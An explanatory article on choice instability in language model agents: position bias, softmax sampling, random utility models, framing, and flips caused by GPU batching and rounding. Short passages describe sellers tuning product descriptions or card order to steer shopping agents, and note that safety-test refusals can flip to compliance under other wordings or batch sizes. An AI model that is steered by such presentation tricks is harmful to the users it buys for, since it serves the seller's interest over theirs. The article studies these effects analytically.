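# Choice instability of language model agents near indifference points

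## How a language model agent makes a choice

Choice instability is the tendency of a language model agent to pick a different option after a change that should make no difference. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when people let it take actions, such as searching a website, calling a software tool or buying a product, often over many steps. The instability is most visible when the options are worth nearly the same, and people often have agents choose between similar products, job applicants or answers to grade.

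Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had language models act as shopping assistants and showed them two product cards at a time. For example, the cards might describe two headphones, the Aeris ANC-700 and the Voltic Studio One. Both cost $129.99 and have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings, and their descriptions list the same drivers, battery life and weight in slightly different words. The model had to answer "Left" or "Right". When the researchers offered seven models two identical products at the same price, with no sales pitch on either, the models chose the first-listed one almost every time, so swapping the cards switched the recommendation to the other product.

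The shopper loses nothing in that case, since the products are the same. But order can also affect the choice when the products differ slightly, and some newer models still show this effect. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose which of two attributes a future update should improve. The order of the attributes had little effect on GPT-5.6-Terra's choices, while Claude-Sonnet-5 changed its pick in nearly half of the decisive cases when the order changed.

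### From prompt to action

The model receives the instructions and the product cards as one sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. From this sequence, its network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The order of the cards is part of the sequence, so putting the Voltic first changes the scores for "Left" and "Right" somewhat. A model may learn in training to disregard order, but its architecture does not guarantee this.

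A formula, the softmax, then turns logits into probabilities. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where u is a token's logit and τ is the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance. Logits of 5.0 and 4.9 give them 52.5% and 47.5% at temperature 1, while logits of 5.0 and 1.0 give 98% and 2%. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0.1 the first pair of logits gives 73% and 27%, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

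The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the draws, so a new seed can produce a new answer from the same prompt. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest logit. Its output is nearly repeatable in practice, but *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), a study of how models choose between résumés and between paint colours, reports occasional variation at temperature zero in every model tested. Users cannot always choose greedy decoding, because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, ignore the temperature setting, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models.

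Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but leaves the two options as close as they were. If the logits are 5.00 and 4.99, it always selects the first token, but a rewording that raises the second logit by 0.02 makes it always select the second. At temperature 1, the same rewording would change each token's probability by about half a percentage point.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and each token they write becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked decisions as they formed during this reasoning. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small text maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, one move at a time. At many points in the reasoning, they forced a choice among the four possible moves and recorded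 the probability of each. The move the model finally made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

When Okcu and colleagues inserted the opening of one decision's reasoning into another decision, the forced move followed the inserted text. A flip can therefore begin before the final word. Sampling a different token in the second sentence, for example, can presumably change the rest of the reasoning and the resulting action.

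Reasoning before a choice does not reliably remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster had four small open models explain their reasoning before choosing between two investment portfolios. The estimated bias toward the portfolio listed first grew in three of the models and reversed in the fourth, which came to favor the one listed second.

In the last step, ordinary software carries out the action that the agent has written as text. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), for example, the agent buys a product by writing a call to a function named add_to_cart. An option that led by 51% to 49% goes into the cart just as one that led by 99% to 1% does, so the action doesn't show how close the choice was. In a long task, each new prompt includes the result of the previous action, so one narrow choice can change the situation in which the agent makes every later choice.

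### Value gaps and near-ties

Here, "value" and "preference" describe patterns in an agent's choices and imply nothing about inner experience. For example, an agent that takes the cheaper of two identical products in 98 trials out of 100 has a preference for the cheaper one. Yin and colleagues use numerical utilities only for intuition and do not claim that the models satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

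The value gap is the difference in value, as inferred from the agent's choices, between its best option and the runner-up. It differs from the logit gap, the difference between the model's two highest next-token scores, because the logit gap also includes whatever the model adds for position or label. Suppose the content of the cards favours the Aeris by 0.2 logits and being in the first slot adds 0.9. "Left" then leads by 1.1 when the Aeris is first and by 0.7 when the Voltic is first, so the model favours the same word in both orders but a different product. Buchanan and Foster isolate the effect of content by showing every menu in both orders and taking half the difference between the two gaps, here (1.1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.2. The Aeris has a small advantage that the order can override, which Yin and colleagues call a fragile preference, as opposed to indifference.

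If the price of the Aeris rises a few cents at a time, the value gap reaches zero at some price, which is the indifference point. Economists similarly define the most that a human buyer will pay as the price at which buying and not buying are equally good. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note this in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, which treats agents as buyers acting for their users. An even split of choices does not prove that an agent has reached this point, because an agent that always takes the first-listed product will also pick each product half the time if the experimenter shows both orders equally often.

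A near-tie is a choice between options whose difference in value is small compared with the disturbances acting on the choice. The same pair of options can be a near-tie for one model and an easy choice for another. In the control with identical products, Buecheler and colleagues found that pricing the first-listed product about 1% higher cancelled its advantage with GPT-4o, but the premium had to be about 14% for GPT-4o mini. When one product cost 5% more than the other, about $6.50 on $130 headphones, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one in 3% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 47%.

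A perturbation is a change that should not matter to the choice, such as a new seed, a swapped order, a different label or a paraphrase. A flip is a change in the option chosen after a perturbation, or on a plain repeat run. An assistant that answers "Left" both before and after the options swap places has flipped, because "Left" now refers to a different option. The flip rate is the share of paired choices that flip, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation. For example, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed the answer to 7% of questions where the model was at least 99.9% certain of its answer, and to more than a third where it was less than 80% certain.

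### Flips, errors and changes of mind

A flip looks much like a mistake or a sensible change of mind in a log of an agent's actions, because in each case the agent did one thing one day and another the next.

A choice can be an error only if there is a right answer. Buchanan and Foster distinguish factual questions from choices between competing ends, which preference has to settle because analysis cannot. There is no right answer when one portfolio has a higher return and the other has a lower risk. If one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk, it is the right choice for almost any investor, and the seven open models in Buchanan and Foster's study chose it in all 1,260 comparisons, whichever portfolio came first.

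A model can also make the same error every time. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. If it had made the same move on every rerun, it would have been consistent and wrong. Testing for both flips and errors therefore requires repeated runs and an answer key. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options, examines consistency first and then correctness. Flips and errors can overlap, since at least one answer is wrong when the answer to a factual question flips.

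A revision is justified when it responds to new information that bears on what the user asked for. If the agent finds on the shop's page that the Voltic now costs $149, or the user mentions wearing glasses and reviewers complain of tight ear pads, the user would want the agent to reconsider. An agent that never reconsidered would score very well on stability but be worse at its job.

During long reasoning, a model can change its leading move without receiving new information. This happened six times in the maze, where the whole grid was visible from the start. Some of these changes may reflect useful work, as when a person traces a route and finds a dead end. But Okcu and colleagues found that changes in the model's reported beliefs did not consistently explain the changes in its leaning. Changes within one run count as a flip only if a second run on the same grid ends in a different move.

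### When a change of wording is trivial

Reusens and colleagues cite a list of four axioms for a rational agent, one of which is invariance to irrelevant context. A change in wording is irrelevant only if it leaves the options, the facts about them and the user's request the same. For example, it is irrelevant whether the user asks which product the assistant would "recommend" or which one it would "suggest". But adding "Recommended by audio experts" to one card gives new information about the product, so an agent that becomes more likely to choose that product may be reasoning well.

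It is sometimes hard to tell whether two descriptions state the same fact. Buecheler and colleagues put "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product's card and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other's. They treat these as two forms of one fact, which is correct as long as every buyer either keeps or returns the product. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the "keep" sentence in 72% of trials, but its choices did not shift when one card gave a percentage and the other gave the equivalent fraction.

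The 72% result seems to be good evidence that the form of a statement affects the model's choice, but weaker evidence that the choice was irrational. Sellers choose what to mention, so a shopper might reasonably wonder why a listing brings up returns. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the sentences, so no seller had a reason for mentioning returns, but the prompt didn't tell the model this.

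### What depends on it

An agent that flips between equally good headphones does little harm. Flips matter more when people draw conclusions from an agent's choices or let the agent act on them. This raises three practical questions.

Benchmarks and leaderboards combine many individual choices into a ranking, which may be unreliable when the top scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* gives an example with human voters. Removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, can change which model ranks first.

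When a model refuses a harmful request or declines to deceive its user in a safety test, it does so under one particular wording and set of random draws. Another laboratory may use different ones, so the finding may not repeat.

Outsiders may also be able to tip the choice. If the order of two product cards decides whether the agent buys the Aeris or the Voltic, a seller would pay to control that order or to add a sentence to the description.

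## How the gap in value sets the chance of a flip

The smaller the gap in value between the best option and the runner-up, the more easily a seller or a new random seed can change the agent's choice. Psychologists worked out this relationship for human judges almost a century ago, and their formulas apply to language models with few changes.

### Random utility models

People who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Someone may find one handwriting sample better than another today and worse tomorrow. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this by supposing that the perceived quality of each sample varies around a typical level from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at the time.

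This is a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / s)

where V(A) and V(B) are the fixed values and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' noise. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

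The chance of a flip depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, has an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Judgments of B vary 1.5 times as much as judgments of A, and judgments of C vary 1.5 times as much as judgments of B. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is 1.5 times as large as the gap between A and B. Similarly, an agent can flip equally often on two pairs of products that are not equally close in value.

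McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of these models, that one person with fluctuating values produces the same choice shares as a population whose members have fixed but different values. Suppose a company's shopping agents pick the Aeris in 70% of logged purchases. Each agent may be wavering, or 70% of them may always pick the Aeris because their instructions differ from the others'. Running the same agent repeatedly can distinguish these two cases, which is not possible from the log alone.

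R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived a similar model in 1959 from an axiom about odds. Under this axiom, if someone is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee, adding juice to the menu doesn't change that ratio. The axiom implies that each option has a weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weight of token i is exp(uᵢ/τ), this is the softmax formula. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat as equivalent to Luce's rule.

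Random noise also leads to Luce's rule if it is independent across options and follows the Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Buchanan and Foster use this result to prove that softmax sampling is exactly the conditional logit model that McFadden developed for human choices in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). A model sampling at temperature τ chooses as if it added τ times a fresh Gumbel draw to each token's logit and took the highest total. Researchers have to infer people's fixed values from their choices, but they can read an open model's logits directly.

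Luce's axiom predicts people's choices poorly when some options are near-copies. McFadden's example is a choice between a pony and a bicycle. If people divide evenly between them and a shop adds a second bicycle in another colour, about half should still choose the pony, but Luce's rule predicts that a third will choose each option. Softmax obeys the axiom within any single prompt. But adding a product changes the prompt, which can change all the logits, so the two-option formulas below do not automatically extend to a page of ten similar headphones.

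### Random sampling

Let g be the logit gap between the tokens for A and B, and ignore all other tokens. The model picks A if B's Gumbel draw is smaller than A's draw plus g/τ. If A's draw is e, this has probability exp(−exp(−e − g/τ)). Averaging over all possible values of e, with the substitution t = exp(−e), gives

p = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−g/τ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

Two independent runs disagree if one picks A and the other picks B, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

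| Logit gap | Chance of picking the leading option, temperature 1 | Chance that two runs disagree, temperature 1 | Chance that two runs disagree, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. The formula 2p(1 − p) also works for an agent that reasons before it acts, if p is the share of complete runs that end in A. In that case, p depends on the whole reasoning process, not on one logit gap.

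Sampling alone cannot raise the flip rate above 0.5 when there are two options. If an agent changes its answer in 80% of trials when the options swap places, the order must be affecting the choice.

Repeating the run and taking the majority answer removes most of this randomness. With a gap of 0.4 at temperature 1, the model picks the leading option 60% of the time, and two single runs disagree 48% of the time. The majority of 101 runs is the wrong option only about 2% of the time, so two majorities disagree about 4% of the time. At an exact tie, the majority is still a coin toss no matter how many runs there are, although the runs show that the split is even.

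Some random flips may not depend on the gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a choice model to agents playing three games in which the agent's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. The model multiplies the value of each action by a precision parameter, which corresponds to 1/τ, before applying softmax. It also allows for lapses, in which the agent picks an action at random regardless of value. With two actions and a lapse rate of 5%, an agent takes the worse action at least 2.5% of the time, and two runs disagree about 5% of the time even when the gap is very large.

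Low precision causes flips mainly near ties, while lapses cause them at any gap, so repeated runs at different gaps can help separate the two. Partly for this reason, Abels and colleagues had each agent play 100 scenarios per game ten times. They also warn that low precision alone doesn't show whether the agent is choosing erratically between actions it has evaluated well or evaluating them badly.

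### A fixed bonus for the first position

Suppose the model uses greedy decoding and the option listed first gets a fixed bonus of b logits. The content of the two options gives A a lead of d logits. When A comes first, it leads by d + b and wins. When B comes first, A's lead is d − b, so B wins if b is larger than d. Swapping the order therefore always flips the choice when d is smaller than b, and never when d is larger.

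In the earlier headphone example, with a gap of 0.2 logits and a bonus of 0.9, the Aeris would need an improvement worth more than 0.7 logits, such as a price cut, to win in both orders.

Sampling makes the threshold less sharp. At temperature 1, the model picks the Aeris 75% of the time when it is listed first and 33% of the time when it is listed second. Swapping the order changes the choice 58% of the time, but rerunning the same prompt also changes it, 37% of the time with the Aeris first and 44% with it second. Measuring how much the order matters therefore requires both the swap and rerun rates.

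More runs in the same order do not remove the bonus, because every run includes it. In a thousand runs with the Voltic first, it would win about two-thirds of the time, which looks like a clear preference for the worse product. Averaging over both orders gives the Aeris, the better product, 54% of the choices. Under greedy decoding, each product would win when listed first, and the Aeris's small lead would show only in the logits.

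Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment broadly fits this account. They counted how often seven open models picked the same slot in both orders, meaning that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% when the researchers had matched the portfolios to be equally good by the model's estimated preferences. The content gap averaged 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 logits in these three groups, respectively. It was above zero even in the matched group, presumably because the estimated preferences were only approximate.

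The bonus can vary between sets of menus. In Llama 3.1 70B it averaged a little under 0.6 logits on two sets and changed little with the difficulty of the choice. But in Qwen 3 8B it averaged 0.3 logits in favour of the first portfolio on one set and about 1.0 in favour of the second on menus drawn at random from the same grid. A threshold measured on one set of choices may therefore be wrong for another.

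### Errors from rewording

A rewording can widen the gap, narrow it or reverse it. Suppose that each rewording shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the model again uses greedy decoding. The choice flips if the shift goes against the leading option and exceeds the gap, so the probability of a flip is Φ(−gap/s). This is Thurstone's formula, with the noise now coming from the wording.

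| Gap | Chance that one rewording flips the original choice | Chance that two rewordings disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| s | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2s | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The values in the last column are higher because both prompts now carry an error. A study that compares paraphrases with one another will therefore report more flips than one that compares each paraphrase with the original, even with the same agent.

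Shifts in the two scores affect the choice only through their difference. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both handwriting samples, which leaves their order unchanged. Similarly, a friendlier prompt might raise the scores of both headphones. If the two products' scores each vary with standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation r, the difference between the errors has standard deviation s = σ√(2(1 − r)). With a gap of 0.5σ, the flip rate is 36% when the errors are uncorrelated and 13% when their correlation is 0.9. Rewording the shared instructions should therefore usually cause fewer flips than rewording one product's description, if the shifts are otherwise similar in size.

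Averaging over different wordings helps here, but rerunning the same prompt still doesn't, since its wording error is the same each time. If the errors of different wordings are independent, averaging the gap over m wordings reduces the standard deviation of the error to s/√m. With a gap of 0.5s, a single rewording reverses the choice 31% of the time, while the average of 16 rewordings reverses it about 2% of the time.

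The flip rate depends little on the assumption that shifts are normally distributed. Using a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, which has the same shape as the noise from sampling, lowers the flip rate at a gap of s from 0.16 to 0.14. The assumption that shifts average zero matters more, because people often choose a wording to favour one option.

### Presentation as an added term

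*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) models this kind of one-sided influence on human shoppers. An option is "framed" if it carries, for example, a best-seller banner or a platform's endorsement. An unframed option x is worth u(x), and a framed one is worth u(x) + v(x), where v(x) is zero or positive. The shopper picks the option with the highest total. Position bias fits the same scheme if the frame is the slot the model favours, whether first or second, and v is the bonus b.

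In this model, a frame can make its own option more attractive but cannot change the value of any other option. So if an agent buys the plain Aeris while the Voltic has a banner, it should still buy the Aeris after the banner is removed. An agent that switches to a third product does not fit the model, because removing the banner makes no product more attractive.

Combining the added term with Luce's rule gives the frame-dependent Luce model, in which framing changes an option's weight. Suppose three products are equally good, the temperature is 1 and a banner adds 0.4 logits to one of them. Its share rises from 33% to 43%, and the other two fall to 29% each. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that choices fit the model if and only if they meet two conditions. The odds between two products must stay the same unless one of them gains or loses a frame, and an unframed product must sell more often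 when fewer of its rivals have frames.

Choice shares can look consistent with a model in which each frame only adds value to its own product, even when that model can't produce them. In one of Cheung and Masatlioglu's examples, buyers choose product a 70% of the time when no product is framed, 45% when either b or c is framed, and 10% when both are. Framing b or c alone draws away 25 percentage points. Under the model, framing both can draw away at most 50 points, because one of the two frames alone would have been enough to win over each buyer who leaves. Product a should therefore keep at least 20%. If an agent produced these shares, the two frames would have to be interacting, and measuring each separately would underestimate their joint effect. Experiments are needed to test whether real models' choices fit a single set of values at all.

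### Are flips between near-equal options harmless?

When two options are nearly equal, choosing the worse one loses almost no value, so these flips may seem harmless. Buchanan and Foster argue this for identical portfolios, where position bias has no economic consequence. They also write that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% and 42% they report for comparisons between different portfolios.

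By the agent's own values, the argument holds up fairly well even when the options differ. In the rewording model, a flip costs the agent the gap, so the expected loss is

expected loss = gap × Φ(−gap/s)

The average loss from flips is largest, at about 0.17s, when the gap is about 0.75s, where s is the typical shift in the gap from rewording. It falls to about 0.05s when the gap is 0.1s, because each flip loses little, and when the gap is 2s, because flips are rare. If s is equivalent to $5, the agent loses at most about 85 cents per purchase on average. With random sampling at temperature τ, the average loss is at most about 0.28τ logits. A fixed position bonus b can cause a larger loss. Whenever the gap is below b, the agent takes the worse option in one of the two orders, so if the order is random, it loses up to b/2 on average.

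However, these calculations use the agent's values, which may be very different from the user's. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's attitude to risk with the formula V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. A model with a β of 0.0042, close to their estimates for several models, places almost equal value on a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a 10% expected return and a standard deviation of 35%. For a cautious investor with a β of 0.01, the safer portfolio is better by the equivalent of 7 percentage points of return. For a bold investor with a β of 0.001, the riskier portfolio is better by 3.8 points. The agent is nearly indifferent whichever investor it serves, so rewording the prompt could lead it to choose the wrong portfolio for either.

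An agent can also be indifferent, or nearly so, between options whose difference matters a lot to people who are not party to the choice. In the formula that Abels and colleagues use for their games, an agent can put weight on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. An agent that puts all the weight on its own earnings is exactly indifferent between two actions that pay it the same, even if one of them leaves the partner with nothing. A hiring agent may be nearly indifferent between two applicants who both badly need the job, and a trading agent may be nearly indifferent about using an insider's tip, even though other investors would mind.

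Small effects on individual choices also add up when they all favour the same party. Suppose agents make a million purchases of $130 headphones, choosing each time between two equally good products. Random flips would split the $130 million about evenly between the sellers. If the agents used greedy decoding and had a bias towards the first slot, the seller in that slot would get all of it, though no shopper would be worse off.

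A seller who can test descriptions before publishing them has a further advantage. If the rival product leads by s, a single rewording flips the choice 16% of the time, but at least one of ten independent rewordings flips it 82% of the time. If the rival leads by 2s, ten rewordings still have a 21% chance of producing a flip. The limit of 0.17s no longer applies, because the seller keeps the wording that worked and shows it to everyone. If the rival leads by s and s is worth $5, each shopper whose agent reads the winning description loses $5.

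## Flips when the prompt does not change

Models often produce different texts from the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which engineers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

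Both continuations are true because Queens is part of New York City, so different text does not always mean a different answer. But outputs can also diverge at a token that determines the choice, such as a shopping agent's "Left" or "Right".

### How server load changes the logits

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

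Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

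A network adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the graphics processor (GPU). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d on a GPU with two processing units. If the request is alone, the software splits the work so that one unit computes a + b and the other computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. If the batch holds four requests, both units have enough to do without splitting, so a single unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The other users' requests affect this sum only by changing the size of the batch.

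A shopper's agent might therefore send the same prompt at noon and at midnight and get slightly different logits. If "Left" leads by 2 logits, the choice stays the same. If the two words' logits are almost equal, the other word may come out ahead. Some gaps are too small for BF16 to represent. Between 4 and 8, its neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart, so it would store logits of 5.00 and 4.99 as the same number. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, breaks such ties by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

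Rounding can also depend on how much of a text the server has already processed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a server groups its sums differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates the next 50 itself. Replaying an agent's run by pasting its log into a new prompt can therefore change the rounding, even on an idle server.

### Batch size or random timing?

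A common explanation is random timing. A GPU's processing units work in parallel, and if the GPU adds their results in whatever order they finish, the sum can differ between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of these parallel tasks.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Some GPU operations add results in order of arrival, but the computation that produces a model's next token normally uses none of them. The result did change when the engineers changed the number of rows, which corresponds to the batch size.

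The engineers then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This result alone does not rule out timing as the main cause, because a fixed order would also remove any effect of timing. The repeated multiplication is better evidence that timing is not the main cause.

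Batch size can also change decisions. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, re-ran 55 cases in which the batch size had seemed to change how a small model's answer scored, for example from a refusal to compliance. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard kernels of vLLM, another program for running models, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. After reading the candidate changes by hand, Kadadekar put the rate of real changes in behaviour at about 0.16% of the full set.

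Identical reruns usually agree, but not always. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GH200 chips, a rerun matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The cause was one routine in an Nvidia software library, and reruns became identical once the researchers switched it off. A tester should therefore rerun the same batch before attributing a flip to batch size.

### How far results can move

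Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each setting in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely than BF16. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings in BF16 and zero in FP32.

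Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The wording of the answers was much less stable than the scores. The BF16 answers diverged at some point for over 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

These settings differ in hardware as well as batch size, so a user of a single server should see less variation. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on SGLang, the answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5%.

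Longer outputs are more likely to change because every token is another chance to flip. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five open models, counting only the tokens up to the first difference in each answer. If every token had an independent 0.3% chance of flipping, a 20-token answer would change 6% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 95% of the time. Real flips are less evenly spread. In Gond and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference. The texts then diverged quickly, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

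### Do these flips happen only near ties?

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, provide the most direct test. They ran each text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in FP16: once alone, once more alone as a control, and once in a batch of 32. They recorded the model's highest logits at 32,640 points. The two solo runs always matched, which also supports the batch-size explanation. Batching changed the top token at 62 points, all of which had a logit gap below 0.05. These were 4.4% of the 1,405 points with gaps that small.

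This is partly arithmetic, since a shift can reverse the top two tokens only if it is at least as large as the gap between them. The small size of the shifts, at most 0.086 logits, is more informative.

The size of the shifts depends largely on the number format. The table shows a second set of runs on the same small model alongside Yuan and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Format | Distance between neighbouring values from 8 to 16 | Flips in 32,640 points (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy (Yuan and colleagues) |
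|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 320 | 9.15 points |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 45 | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

The gap that counts as a near-tie therefore depends on the number format. In BF16, a version of the small model that the researchers had trained on GSM8K flipped at gaps of up to 0.5 logits.

Flip rates also depend on tensor shape, the dimensions of the blocks of numbers that the GPU processes, which vary with text length and batch size. In one BF16 test, batching had no effect on 512-token texts. On 384-token texts, it had no effect in batches of 32 but shifted the logit gap at about 54% of points in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who used only 512-token texts could therefore miss the problem.

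Most of the models Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested are small. They also measured flip rates of 1.04% and 0.42% in two models with about 7 billion parameters, but they loaded these in a compressed form that changes the arithmetic. Chu and colleagues provide better evidence on larger models. In the four Llama and Qwen models they tested, which have up to 14 billion parameters, every flip was between tokens ranked in the top three, and at least 94% were between the top two.

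The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fits the near-tie account less well. In about 10% of its flips, one of the two competing tokens ranked below 50th in the batched run. When Chu and colleagues rechecked every step with a gap below 8 logits, 2.5% of the model's answers still differed from the reference, so some flips must have occurred at larger gaps. At temperature 1, a token that trails by 8 logits has at most about a 1 in 3,000 chance of selection, which is hardly a near-tie, although Chu and colleagues describe this model as having a wider near-tie region.

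One possible explanation is that rounding errors sometimes grow inside the network. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that tiny changes to a model's input usually vanish in the early layers but occasionally grow enormously. They also adjusted the internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens almost tied, then moved it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring points had different top tokens about 16% of the time. No clean boundary separated the two answers, so the outcome very close to a tie is practically unpredictable.

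### Tokens without close competitors

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities vary, including when the text stays the same. They ran prompts 50 times alongside changing sets of other requests, using four models and four types of GPU. The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. A token with a probability near 1, which has no close competitor, was almost unaffected.

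The softmax formula explains this. With two tokens at temperature 1, a small shift Δg in the logit gap changes the probability p of the first token by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)Δg

A shift of 0.1 logits moves a probability of 0.50 by 2.5 percentage points, but moves a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points.

Rounding can also change the choices of an agent that samples with a fixed seed. The seed repeats the random draw, but if the probability of "Left" rises from 50% to 52.5%, about one draw in 40 gives a different word. Under greedy decoding, the same shift would not change the choice between tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, because their logits differ by 1.4.

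Fu and colleagues suggest that testers could estimate how prone a model is to these flips from the token probabilities in a single run. This would take much less compute than running each prompt 50 times, although the DeepSeek results suggest it could miss some flips.

### Remedies and their costs

People who use a model through a company's servers can do little about rounding, while those who run one themselves have several options. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that agent programs built on GPT-4.1 remained nondeterministic at temperature zero because the model is closed.

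**Higher precision.** FP32 removes nearly all of these flips but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. But in Chu and colleagues' test on one GPU, Llama 3.1 8B took about 4.5 times as long with LayerCast as with BF16.

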